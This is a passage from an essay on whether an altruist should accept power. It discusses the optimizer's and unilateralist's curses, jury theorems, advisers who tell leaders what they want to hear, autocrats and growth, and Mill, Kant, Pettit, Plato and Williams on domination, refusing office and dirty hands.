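| Average estimate for the best-looking one | 0 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.54 |

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof, for options of any value, that the option with the highest estimate is not underestimated on average. The proof compares this option, the favourite, with the best option, which has the highest true value. The favourite's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and its true value is no higher, so its error (estimate minus true value) is at least as large. The best option's error averages zero, so the favourite's error averages zero or more.

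Disappointment is not always harmful. If all ten programmes are worthless and free, it makes no difference which one she picks. But suppose each worthless programme costs 1, and she buys the best-looking one if she estimates its value at more than 1. With one programme on offer, she buys it 16 per cent of the time. With ten, at least one estimate is above 1 about 82 per cent of the time, so the extra options raise her average loss from 0.16 to 0.82.

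The curse is weaker when the options differ in true value. If three programmes are worth −1, 0 and 1, she picks the best one 73 per cent of the time, and her average disappointment is 0.54. The original article gave this figure as 0.22, but Smith and Winkler corrected it in 2007. Disappointment also shrinks when the estimates share errors, because an error that raises every estimate equally does not make any one programme look better than the rest.

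Smith and Winkler's remedy is to discount each estimate according to how unreliable it is. If programmes of a certain kind are worth m on average, with variance τ², and the estimates have errors with variance σ², the discounted value is

m + τ²/(τ² + σ²) × (estimate − m)

Suppose health programmes are worth 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A small pilot study estimates the value of a new screening programme at 10, with a standard error of 10, and large trials estimate the value of a vaccination programme at 6, with a standard error of 2. The discounted values are 2 for screening and 5.2 for vaccination, so the minister should choose vaccination, although screening had the higher estimate.

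A programme's discounted value is the average true value of all the programmes that would look the same to the agent. If she chooses the programme with the highest discounted value, then on average it will be as good as she expects. By the inclusion argument, extra options also can't lower the expected value of her choice.

The director can also discount her own prospects. Suppose ministers produce 40 units on average, with a standard deviation of 30, and her estimate that she would produce 100 has a standard error of 60. The discounted figure is 52, which is still above the 42 she needs to justify leaving the hospital.

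Ben-Haim asks where the figures for m and τ are supposed to come from. Vaccination programmes have a long record, but a minister who wants to merge all the country's hospitals may be the first person able to try it. She can discount her estimate only by guessing how such plans usually turn out.

### When anyone can act alone

In the mid-nineteenth century, Australia had virtually no wild rabbits, although many people could have introduced them. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, imported a dozen or two from England. He reportedly thought that a few rabbits would do little harm and provide some hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

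Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, use this case to illustrate what can happen when several people can each take a step that affects everyone. If each of N well-meaning agents has an independent chance p of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, the chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

With five agents and a 10 per cent chance of error each, the act happens 41 per cent of the time. With twenty agents, the figure is 88 per cent. This is true even if none of them is selfish or biased towards action, because the most optimistic estimate determines the outcome, as it does when a minister picks the best-looking of ten programmes.

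A veto creates the opposite problem. If any of the five can block a good act, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it harmful, the group blocks it 41 per cent of the time. The next table compares four ways for the same five people to decide.

| Who decides | Harmful act goes ahead | Good act does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the five can act | 41% | 0.001% |
| One person, named in advance | 10% | 10% |
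| A majority | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five must agree | 0.001% | 41% |

The curse is therefore a reason against giving the same power to one more agent, since a fifth agent raises the risk of the harmful act from 34 to 41 per cent. But giving all the power to one agent would reduce the risk to 10 per cent, so the curse is not a reason against doing that.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which agents in this position should become less willing to act alone, until the group no longer acts too often. They can start by sharing their evidence. If they can't talk to each other, each can ask what the act would be worth if everyone else had judged it less favourably. In one example, the true values of possible acts and the errors in agents' estimates both vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If only one agent can act, she should do so whenever her estimate is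 above 0. If two can, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and if four can, at least 1.

People who can't do this calculation can keep their own opinion but let a law, a vote or a named person decide. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, until they could discuss its dangers. They kept to the agreement until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for the research.

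Each remedy has limits. Sharing evidence doesn't help if the question is whether to reveal a dangerous discovery. National laws don't help if any of twenty countries could cool the whole planet by releasing sulphate particles, because the most optimistic government can permit it. Voting requires a decision about who should vote. Two of three agents may favour an act that would harm millions of other people, and someone who intends to go ahead whatever the result can still vote.

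The principle would also have stopped some people who were right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought nobody should. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* adds Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, and argues that people already face strong pressure to conform. A reader replied that the model assumes the agents share an aim, and that in cases like Ellsberg's they did not. Successes may also be easier to remember than failures. In an earlier draft, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) mention another drawback, that conformity helps powerful groups hold together. The public may be safer if each boss in a criminal cartel is ready to leave whenever he thinks best.

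In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) thinks existing institutions already prevent much of the damage from the curse. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later tests exist to catch them. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. An agent with new powers that the law does not yet regulate well should therefore be especially careful about acting alone.

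*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* points out that the main result depends on the agents being irrational. Five agents with the same aim could agree that four of them will never act, so a perfectly rational group does no worse than one agent would. Real people do not manage this. *It Only Takes One* reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, in which people often acted when they expected only a small benefit, even though others might have known more. They were also reluctant to bear sole responsibility for a bad result, which partly offset their lack of caution.

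### What other judges can add

In the table above, a majority makes fewer mistakes than its individual members because those who are right usually outvote one who is wrong. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this effect in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that his theorem concerns a majority vote between two options and makes assumptions about the voters' competence and independence.

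Suppose each of three judges is independently right with probability 0.6. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8 per cent of the time. With eleven such judges, the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time, and with 101, about 98 per cent.

Suppose a decision does 100 units of good when it is right and 100 of harm when it is wrong. A judge who is right 60 per cent of the time produces 20 units of good on average, and a panel of eleven such judges deciding by majority vote produces about 51. Doubling one judge's power would raise the average only to 40, so sharing this decision is worth more. But if each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time, the panel is right only about 25 per cent of the time.

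Sharing a decision can also make it worse when one person has unusually good judgment. Suppose the minister is right 80 per cent of the time and decides by majority vote with two colleagues who are each right 60 per cent of the time. The majority is right 74.4 per cent of the time, so patients would do better if she decided alone. If both options are initially equally likely to be right, she should change her mind only when at least four such colleagues disagree with her and none agrees.

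The assumption of independence is harder to satisfy. If eleven judges all follow the same briefing, and it is right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right 60 per cent of the time too. If they follow it half the time and judge independently the rest of the time, the majority is right about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent if they always judge independently. Adding more judges can't raise this above 80 per cent, because they still all follow the briefing half the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann argue in *Jury Theorems* (2016) that independence and competence are fundamentally in tension. For instance, reading the same good evidence makes judges more competent, but it also makes them likely to be wrong together.

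### Whether advice can replace shared control

The minister might get the benefit of a panel without giving anyone else a vote. If she is right 60 per cent of the time, she can ask ten equally good advisers, count her own opinion as the eleventh and follow the majority. She will then be right 75 per cent of the time and can still overrule them in an emergency. If their advice is honest and free, it can't hurt her as long as she uses it well.

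But her power over the advisers may change their advice. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) studies firms in which workers' pay depends on how a supervisor judges their work. This pay scheme is meant only to make people work harder. But if the supervisor can't check a report directly, she has to compare it with her own opinion, so workers have a reason to report what they think she believes. In this model, a firm may do better without incentive pay, because workers are more honest when their pay doesn't depend on the supervisor's judgment.

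If five of the minister's ten advisers repeat her opinion, she always has six of the eleven votes, so the majority is right only as often as she is, 60 per cent of the time. If all ten repeat it, she also becomes overconfident, because she treats their agreement as independent, and eleven independent judges who agreed would be right about 99 per cent of the time. She may then adopt the policy that does 100 units of good if she is right and 300 of harm if she is wrong. Because she is right only 60 per cent of the time, the policy does 60 units of harm on average.

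Better contracts may solve part of the problem. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that the right contract can make a worker both work hard and tell the truth. But an adviser still has to believe that his superior will honour the contract after he has embarrassed her. In the dictator's dilemma, a frightened ruler's officials have little reason to believe this.

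Advisers may slant their advice even if they share nearly all of a decision-maker's aims. In *Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013) model an adviser who knows how good several projects are and wants the decision-maker to approve one. She can also approve none, an option he values less than she does. He therefore sometimes recommends a project that is easier to defend, even when both would prefer another. For example, an official who wants a new clinic might propose a handsome building in the capital because he expects the minister to reject a more useful one in a village.

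Sometimes nobody in an organisation wants to hear bad news. In Bénabou's *Groupthink*, people's hopes for the future affect how they feel now, so they may prefer to ignore warnings. He finds that such denial is contagious when it harms others. If colleagues make a programme's failure worse by ignoring it, the truth becomes more painful for everyone else, which gives them more reason to ignore it too.

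Advice can therefore provide some of the benefit of shared control, but the minister has to keep it independent of her own views. She can ask for written opinions before she gives hers, and consult people whose careers don't depend on her. Board members with votes can stop her even if she won't listen, though they may also repeat her opinion if she appoints them.

### What leaders do to economic growth

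Economic growth affects who leads a country, so comparing countries under different leaders does not show whether leaders affect growth. *National Leadership and Economic Growth* notes that coups are less likely when growth is good, and that American presidents are less likely to win re-election during recessions. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, therefore studied leaders since the Second World War who died in office from natural causes or accidents. The timing of such deaths seems unrelated to the economy.

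They found that growth changed after these deaths, and that the effects were strongest in autocracies, where leaders faced fewer constraints. Their estimates imply that leaders' contributions to growth have a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points a year. After ten years, a country would be about 16 per cent richer under a leader one standard deviation above average than under an average leader, and about 14 per cent poorer under a leader one standard deviation below.

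These results are about the spread of outcomes, and don't show that powerful leaders are better or worse on average. Suppose a decision brings each hospital an average benefit of 1, with a standard deviation of 1. If a minister makes one decision for 100 hospitals, the total benefit averages 100, with a standard deviation of 100. If 100 directors decide separately and their errors are independent, the total still averages 100, but the standard deviation is only 10. If the results are normally distributed, the minister has a 16 per cent chance of doing net harm, while the directors together have almost none.

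An altruist who cares only about the expected total would have no preference between these two arrangements. The wider spread of outcomes matters if a large loss does more harm than an equally large gain can repair, for instance because the loss makes the health service collapse.

A believer in benevolent dictators might reply that good ones are worth the risk. According to Quartz, many people regard Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Paul Kagame of Rwanda as benevolent dictators. *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* (Rizio and Skali, 2020) looked for such leaders in 133 countries between 1858 and 2010. Some autocrats will preside over unusually good growth by luck. If 1,000 autocrats had no effect on growth, a test that wrongly picked out 2.5 per cent in each direction would still make about 25 look good and 25 look bad.

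Rizio and Skali found that autocrats with unusually good growth were only about as common as chance would predict, while those with unusually bad growth were significantly more common than chance would predict. Growth under the apparently good autocrats was also not significantly different from growth before they took power. This suggests that the extra variation in growth under autocrats is mostly on the bad side, though it does not prove that no autocrat ever helped.

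It is also hard to tell which leaders were good. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated the contributions of individual leaders and found that few were statistically significant. Suppose luck changes a country's growth by 5 points in a typical year, independently of other years. Over a six-year term, luck still moves average annual growth by about 2 points, which is more than the 1.5 points by which leaders typically differ. By the formula for discounting estimates, a leader whose country grew 4 points a year faster than expected over that term should get credit for only about 1.4 of them. The autocrat who looks most successful has the highest of many noisy estimates, so admirers probably give that leader too much credit.

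According to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, later research compared economic growth in democracies and different kinds of autocracy across 179 countries from 1960 to 2010. It controlled for lasting differences between countries, global shocks and downturns before a change of regime. The slower growth of autocracies was concentrated in personalist regimes, in which one person dominates. Growth in autocracies with organised parties, legislatures or military constraints was statistically indistinguishable from growth in democracies.

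These studies are evidence that weak constraints lower average growth as well as widening its spread, although rulers may find it easier to seize personal power in countries with other problems. Some of the rulers stole, while others meant well and made mistakes, so we can't tell from the growth figures how much of the damage came from bad judgment. A ruler with good aims would not steal, but her officials might still be afraid to tell her that a policy was failing.

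## Whether being controlled harms the people power is meant to help

Even if the minister keeps her aims, judges every policy correctly and makes everyone healthier, her patients could still object that she decides things they should decide for themselves. The argument that more power is never worse excludes this objection by assuming that only outcomes matter, not who controls whom.

The objection may be that control is bad for people because it makes them less capable, less active or less happy, or that it is bad for them in itself, even if they suffer in no other way.

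### A despot who makes no mistakes

John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), argues that being controlled damages people's abilities. He attacks the common saying that absolute monarchy would be the best form of government if the despot were sure to be good. He grants, for the sake of argument, that the despot would pass good laws, choose honest officials and keep taxes low. This is a large concession, since one person with limited time would have to know what was happening in every district.

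Even then, Mill thinks, the people would suffer from having nothing to decide. Few people bother to think hard about a question if their answer will make no difference, so a nation whose ruler does all the thinking about public affairs will forget how to think about them. Mill also expects people's sympathies to shrink, because someone who can do nothing for his country will stop caring about it. *That the Ideally Best Form of Government is Representative Government* concludes that taking part in even the smallest public function is useful.

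Suppose the minister makes every important decision in the country's hospitals herself. They produce 100 units a year during her ten years in office, but only 30 a year in the next ten, because nobody else has learned to run them. If she lets the hospitals decide, they make some mistakes and produce 80 a year, then 70 a year after she leaves. Over the twenty years, the hospitals produce 1,300 units if she decides everything and 1,500 if she doesn't.

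A kind despot could prevent much of this damage by using less of his power. Mill imagines one who allows a free press and elected councils but keeps the final say. Sooner or later, a majority will oppose something he wants. He can then give way, which makes him a constitutional king, or overrule them, which starts a conflict that Mill thinks he must eventually lose. Until then, people hold their liberties "on sufferance", because he could revoke them at any time.

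Mill even claims that in a civilised country a good despot does more harm than a bad one, because people lose the spirit to resist. He thinks the mild rule of Augustus prepared the Romans for the cruelty of Tiberius. This is thin evidence for such a strong claim, and the civil wars before Augustus may have exhausted the Romans as much as his rule did. In *On Liberty*, Mill also defended despotism over peoples he called barbarians, as long as it aimed at their improvement and ended once free discussion could improve them. But a ruler who decides for himself when his subjects are ready can keep postponing the end of his rule.

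### Making people happy by force

In *Theory and Practice* (1793), Immanuel Kant objects to benevolent control regardless of its effect on people's abilities. If a government treated its subjects as a father treats his children, they would have to rely on the ruler's opinion of how they ought to be happy, and on his kindness in wanting them to be happy at all. Kant calls this "the greatest conceivable despotism", because the subjects would have no rights. Since people disagree about what happiness is, he thinks the law should leave each of them free to pursue it in their own way, as long as others can do the same.

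Kant does accept some coercion. His test of a just law is whether a whole people could agree to it. A war tax levied on everyone in proportion can pass this test even if the people think the war is unnecessary, but a tax that exempts some landowners and not others of the same class fails. By this reasoning, a minister could tax people to pay for clinics, but she could not force an adult into treatment purely for his own good.

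The test is what people could agree to, so a ruler can apply it without consulting anyone. Robert Taylor argues that Kant supported enlightened absolutism throughout, as a stage on the way to a democracy that the monarch himself would introduce. Kant also denied the vote to women, and to servants and others who sold their labour rather than a product, so a wig-maker could vote but a barber could not. He admitted the line was hard to draw.

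### The kind master

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), the philosopher Philip Pettit objects even to power that its holder never uses. He builds on the views of Thomas Hobbes and Isaiah Berlin. Hobbes thought people were unfree only when something stopped them from doing what they wanted. Berlin pointed out that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison, and concluded that freedom requires every door to be open, including those a person has no wish to use. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who can shut the doors at will, because people would then pass only with the doorkeeper's permission.

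Roman republicans made the same point about slaves. A slave whose master is kind may do as he pleases all his life, but only because the master lets him. Pettit calls this domination. He thinks a husband dominates his wife if the law gives him powers over her, and an employer dominates his staff if he can dismiss them at will, even if the husband and the employer behave well. Pettit's rough test of freedom is whether people can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference.

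One might reply that the slave's only problem is the risk that his master will turn cruel. An expected-value calculation can include that risk, just as it includes the risk of value drift. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, agrees that the risk is a reason for concern, but thinks the master's power is another, however unlikely he is to use it. This is hard to settle by argument, because people who see nothing wrong with a master who is certain to stay kind have no reason to accept Pettit's conclusion.

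Niko Kolodny, another philosopher, thinks the main evil in such cases is being ranked as someone's inferior. Pettit illustrates the difference with Torvald and his wife Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. As Pettit reads Kolodny, Torvald could put things right by refusing to use or welcome his legal power over Nora. Pettit thinks she would remain unfree until she had adequate protection from that power. So if Kolodny is right, a good agent can avoid wronging people through her own conduct, but if Pettit is right, they also need protection from her power.

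Kolodny also objects that Pettit's account makes domination inescapable, because any group of strangers could join forces against anyone. Pettit answers that strangers who might form such a group do not yet have power over anyone, just as a man who might one day buy slaves is not yet a master.

### When added power subtracts from the goal

Suppose parliament offers the minister the power to order people into treatment. Using it would add 12 units of health to the 108 that the ministry and the hospital produce. But her goal also includes people's control over their own lives, and they would lose 20 units of that. The effect of giving her the power depends on whether the loss comes from her orders or from her having the power to give them.

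| | She refuses the power | She has it but never uses it | She uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her orders cause the loss | 108 | 108 | 100 |
| Her power causes the loss | 108 | 88 | 100 |

The inclusion argument holds in the first row, because she can leave the power unused and lose nothing. It fails in the second row, because getting the power removes the old outcome, in which patients are healthy and nobody can order them into treatment. Once she has the power, her best option is to use it, but refusing it would have been better.

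In both rows, control counts as one good among others, which enough health can outweigh. If forced treatment added 25 units instead of 12, using the power would bring the total to 113, and the minister should accept it. A follower of Kant would reject this calculation. If it is wrong to force an adult to be healthy for his own sake, the minister has to choose the best policy that forces nobody, however many units she gives up.

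Power over disease need not harm people in this way. A new drug that added 12 units would bring the total to 120, because it would let the minister cure people without letting her interfere in their choices. Cheaper building materials or knowledge of how cholera spreads would also help people without giving her control over them. But such power can become power over people if, for example, the minister alone has the drug and decides case by case who gets it. Patients then have good reason to flatter her. A law entitling everyone with the disease to treatment would keep the 12 units and remove the reason for flattery. Pettit supports welfare laws partly because people in need may otherwise accept contracts that put them at someone's mercy.

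### What people will pay to stay in charge

An altruist who takes into account people's control over their lives needs some idea of how much they value it. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured this in a laboratory. One participant in each pair could either make a decision that affected both people's earnings or hand it to the other. She first stated the minimum effort the other person would have to make for her to hand it over, which was the level at which she was indifferent between keeping the decision and giving it up.

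The experimenters later offered her the same two sets of chances as plain lotteries, with no decision attached. If she cared only about money, she would have valued them equally. On average, participants valued the lottery with the chances they faced when handing over the decision about 17 per cent more, so they had been willing to give up that much to stay in charge.

This is only indirect evidence about people under someone else's control, because the participants who gave up money were the ones with the power. The result also gives a minister a reason to examine her motives, since she may want a power partly because she enjoys deciding. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) tested whether people in France and Japan value control out of a desire for power, self-reliance or independence from others. People in both countries valued control, but only self-reliance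 had a significant effect. The result for independence weakens any defence of Pettit that appeals to what people want, though he could reply that a person can suffer a wrong without minding it.

### How people respond to control and to a vote

Control can also make people less willing to cooperate. In *Distrust*, Falk and Kosfeld (2004) studied a game in which one player, the agent, had 120 units and could give some to another, the principal, who received two units for each one given. The principal could first impose a minimum transfer, but most did not. In the version published in 2006, average transfers were as follows.

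| Minimum the principal could impose | Transfer by free agents | Transfer by controlled agents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 |

A minimum makes selfish agents give more and generous ones give less. Suppose that without one, six agents in ten would give nothing and the other four would give 30 each, for an average of 12. With a minimum of 10, the selfish agents give 10 each. The average falls to 10 if the generous ones also drop to 10, but rises to 14 if they drop only to 20.

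Later evidence suggests that generous agents usually react less strongly to control than they did in the original study. Ploner and Ziegelmeyer (2007), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, failed to reproduce the result for the minimum of 10. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2025), in *Hidden costs of control*, first published in 2012, retested the two lower minimums with 476 participants in four samples. They largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but these were usually too small to outweigh its benefits. Landry, Lange and colleagues, in *Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?*, found little sign of such costs in data from nearly 3,000 households. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) note that results differ between countries and suggest that a country's institutions may affect how its people react.

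An agent who transfers less keeps more, so these experiments don't show that control harms the people being controlled. They matter to a minister mainly because she relies on doctors' goodwill, and doctors may do only the minimum once she sets one.

People may respond better to a rule they have chosen. In an experiment published in 2010, Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman had groups play a game in which each player gained by cheating, although all did better if everyone cooperated than if everyone cheated. The players then voted on whether to fine anyone who cheated a cooperative partner. The fine was large enough that a player whose partner cooperated did best by cooperating too.

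Groups that vote for such a fine may simply contain more cooperative people. To allow for this, a computer decided at random whether to count the votes or make the choice itself, so the experimenters could compare people who had voted the same way. The fine raised cooperation about 40 per cent more when the players had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it. This may be partly because players learn from the result of a vote what the others want, which helps them trust one another. The experiment supports Mill's belief that participation changes how people behave, but a short game can't show whether a generation under a good despot would lose its abilities.

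### Consent and the right to object

Pettit thinks citizens can escape domination by a powerful government if together they control how it uses its power. The state must not be able to keep people in the country against their will, single out individuals, or impose whatever laws it likes. This requires elections, independent courts, and the freedom to protest and challenge officials.

Pettit's test is whether people who lose from a decision have good reason to regard it as tough luck. Suppose the government builds a prison next to a man's house. He is unlucky if fair procedures would have put it there whoever owned the house, but he is at a minister's mercy if it is there only because she dislikes him. A minister's power to order treatment would be easier to defend if a law listed the diseases it covered, a court heard appeals and voters could get the law repealed. Pettit leaves open how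 well real institutions can pass his test.

Kolodny, following Thomas Simpson, objects that a public strong enough to control the state could dominate any individual. Pettit replies that citizens can act together only in the ways their institutions provide. For example, drivers avoid collisions by following the same rules of the road, but those rules do not give them a plan for attacking cyclists. The reply is more convincing for an individual than for an unpopular minority, which may lose one vote after another unless courts protect it.

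### Urgent need

Someone who is bleeding to death needs a competent surgeon more than a say in how the hospital is run. If people understand what they would give up and still choose the help, an altruist who respects their choices has a reason to provide it. But a person who will die without help may agree to anything, so his agreement counts for more if he can withdraw it once he is safe. Kant held that nobody can give up all his rights by contract, because he would also be giving up the right to make contracts. Mill accepted a temporary dictatorship in an extreme emergency, but only if the dictator, like Solon in Athens, used all his power to remove whatever kept the people from being free.

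Refusing power also may not free anyone, because someone worse may take it. If the power to order treatment comes with the ministry, patients will be subject to it whether or not the director accepts the post. If this counts as a loss of 20 under her goal, whoever is minister, it lowers both totals equally and gives her no reason to refuse. But it gives her a reason to accept the post and then ask parliament to abolish the power for every minister, including herself.

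## Whether refusing power is selfish or altruistic

On the original figures, the public gains 58 units of good a year if the hospital director becomes minister. She may still want to refuse, because ministers work long hours, face attacks in the newspapers, and eventually have to close a hospital ward. Her friends might call a refusal modest, but patients who fare worse under the other candidate might say she put her own comfort first.

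### Plato's reluctant rulers

Plato discusses this kind of reluctance in the *Republic* (trans. Paul Shorey, in *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1930). His character Socrates argues that ruling, like medicine, benefits someone other than the person who does it. A doctor's skill produces health for the patient, and the doctor gains only from the fee. Rulers therefore need an incentive too, which may be money, honour or a penalty for refusing. Good people don't rule for money, because they don't want to be called hirelings or thieves, and they don't crave honour. They rule to avoid the penalty, and "the chief penalty is to be governed by someone worse". Socrates adds that in a city of good men, people would compete to avoid office as eagerly as they now compete for it.

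David Sedley (2007), in *Philosophy, Forms, and the Art of Ruling*, calls this reason for ruling selfish. Once a good man takes office, he has to look after his subjects, because that is what ruling is. But nothing obliges him to take office, and he does so because he expects to be worse off if he refuses.

That motive is weak in a large country. If a million residents share the 58 units equally, the director's share is 58 millionths of a unit, and almost any inconvenience of office would outweigh it. She may also be able to afford a private doctor. Shorey's notes quote Cicero, who wrote that he would rather have a bad voyage with someone else steering than steer well for such ungrateful passengers.

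The same fact gives the director an altruistic reason to take the post if she counts what everyone else would lose. Her own share of the 58 units is negligible, but everyone's shares add up to 58. Like Plato's good men, she can take the post to keep someone worse from having it, but for the sake of a million people rather than only her own.

Plato comes closer to this later in the *Republic*, when he describes philosophers who have trained for many years and would like to go on studying. The city's founders order them to take turns governing, because the law is meant to make the whole city happy, not just one class. The philosophers also owe the city for their education, unlike philosophers elsewhere, who taught themselves. Socrates' companion Glaucon is sure they will obey, since the order is just and so are they.

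Scholars disagree about whether this makes the philosophers altruists. Some think that a philosopher who understands goodness itself will want to produce as much good as possible, whoever benefits. Sedley replies that Plato keeps saying the philosophers must be compelled to rule, as he said earlier of good men. On Sedley's reading, their justice explains only why they don't resist the order, and what compels them is still the prospect of living under worse rulers. That would fit the aim of the whole book, because Socrates takes the question to be how justice affects the just person's own happiness, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic* explains. On either reading, the founders who give the order are thinking of the whole city.

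Socrates also claims that a city is best governed when its future rulers are least eager to rule, because people who have a better life to go back to won't fight over office. Choosing reluctant rulers might help keep out corrupt candidates. But lazy people are reluctant too, and once people admire reluctance, ambitious candidates have a reason to fake it. Voters also can't tell from a candidate's reluctance whether she would be good at the job.

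### What refusing can buy

Someone who refuses power can gain comfort, safety and freedom from blame, and can avoid taking part in wrongdoing, but all of these benefits may leave other people worse off. The director, for example, would keep her evenings free and would not have to worry about what happens to ministers who lose office.

Refusing power protects a person from blame, a benefit that is easy to overlook. Suppose a hospital director could become minister, and that 1,000 patients would live under her who would have died under the other candidate, while 50 others would die because of a mistake he would not have made. The families of the 50 would know to blame her, but the 1,000 survivors would not know that she had saved them. If she refuses, 950 more people die, but nobody blames a hospital director for what a minister does. A person who cares mainly about avoiding blame will therefore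 refuse even when accepting would do far more good.

Refusing power to keep one's hands clean is harder to call selfish, because a person who won't do something terrible seems to be acting on principle. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in 1973. George, a chemist in poor health with small children, can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague says that if George refuses, the job will go to another chemist, who will pursue the research with more zeal.

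Suppose the work does 100 units of harm a year under the zealous chemist and 70 under George. Utilitarians, who think the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's well-being, would say that George should take the job, which would also support his family. Williams doubts that this is the right answer, let alone an obvious one. He thinks it leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what others do. If George has to act against his deepest convictions whenever someone else would do worse, then how he lives depends on other people's plans.

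But 30 units of harm a year fall on people who gain nothing from George's integrity. The same objection arises in Williams's second example, where a captain is about to have twenty captives shot but offers to let nineteen go if Jim, a visiting botanist, shoots one himself. The captives beg Jim to agree. Williams concedes that someone might conclude Jim should shoot, though he thinks the answer isn't obvious. A refusal is harder to defend when more people would suffer from it and when their suffering is more certain. The director's choice is easier than George's or Jim's because she has no objection to running a health ministry in itself.

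### When a clear conscience is self-indulgent

In *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, Williams examines the charge that people like George protect their own virtue at others' expense. He thinks the charge is fair when someone cares less about other people than about his own concern for them. For example, a man may do something reckless because he likes to see himself as a great Tristan, rather than out of love for Isolde. A generous person usually thinks about what somebody needs and is pleased that they will get it, while a self-indulgent person is pleased that his generosity will show.

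A utilitarian can be self-indulgent too. Williams imagines someone who, for the sake of the general welfare, abandons a person who depends on him, mainly because he sees himself as a virtuous utilitarian. A brave man who dies for a hopeless cause may be foolish, but his sacrifice makes self-indulgence less likely, though still possible, because people can admire themselves for their sacrifices.

People who refuse to do something terrible often say that it may happen, but not through them. Williams argues that these words do not express any particular motive. The speaker may be afraid of feeling polluted, or too proud to let someone else's threats decide what he does. He may also object to the act for some quite different reason, and be stating his refusal openly.

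Suppose the director turns down the ministry because the next minister will have to close a children's ward. If she is thinking of the children, she should care whether the other candidate would close a second ward too. If she doesn't care, she may just not want her name on the order. Or she may believe that closing a children's ward is wrong, as George believes that making weapons is wrong, and that she must not do it even to prevent someone else from closing two. That refusal would not be selfish, but it would not be altruistic either, because she would be trying to avoid doing wrong rather than to help the children.

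### Whom to trust with disagreeable acts

Nobody can govern for long without doing some things that a decent person dislikes. Williams's examples in *Politics and Moral Character* include misleading people, breaking promises, forming coalitions with distasteful allies and sacrificing the interests of worthy people to those of unworthy ones. He thinks a politician who always refuses to do such things probably can't seriously pursue even the moral aims of politics.

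Williams argues that only politicians who are reluctant to do disagreeable things when they are necessary have much chance of avoiding them when they are unnecessary. An obvious objection is that an honourable person should not be reluctant to do something that serves the greater good. Williams replies that nobody is simply disposed to get every decision right. People judge by habits of feeling and by what their colleagues are willing to hear.

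Suppose a minister has ten opportunities in a year to mislead the public. In two of them, a lie would do 10 units of good each, and in the other eight it would do 5 units of harm each. A minister who lies every time does 20 units of good and 40 of harm, and one who never lies does neither. One who is so reluctant that she lies in only one of the two cases where it would do good does 10 units of good and no harm. That is the best of the three results, although she missed an opportunity to do 10 more units of good.

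Williams also thinks that the reluctance is an accurate response to the act itself. If someone breaks a routine promise to save a drowning child, the person he made it to has no reason to complain once he learns why. But if a minister deceives an ally to save a good law, the ally can understand why she did it and still correctly say that she wronged him. A minister who can't see that she wronged him is dangerous, even if her decision was right.

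If Williams is right, the director's dislike of such acts would help make her a good minister. If everyone who shares that dislike refuses office, only people who don't mind such acts will be left to govern. Williams therefore wants political systems in which decent people can get powerful jobs. He suggests, for instance, that posts just below the top should carry enough prestige to attract people who lack the ambition to go further.

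### Dirty hands, conviction and responsibility

Philosophers call this the problem of dirty hands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, the political theorist Michael Walzer adapted the name from a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. In Walzer's best-known example, a newly elected leader orders the torture of a captured rebel because the rebel may know where bombs are hidden in the city. Walzer argues in *Political Action* (1973) that the leader may have been right to give the order but is still guilty of a serious wrong. Someone who was only a moral man would have refused to give it. Walzer wants the leader to admit his guilt and accept some punishment or penance, rather than pretend to be innocent as someone who was only a politician would.

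The strongest objection is that this looks contradictory, because if the order was right, it is unclear what the leader is guilty of. Walzer begins his article with an earlier disagreement on this point. Thomas Nagel feared that people sometimes have to choose between two wrong courses of action, while R. B. Brandt argued that this could never happen, because there are guidelines and calculations that would settle which one is right. The example of the deceived ally suggests a partial answer. The best available act can still wrong somebody, who may then deserve an apology or compensation. It is less clear that anyone should punish a leader for doing what he ought to have done, and the threat of punishment might make the next leader refuse.

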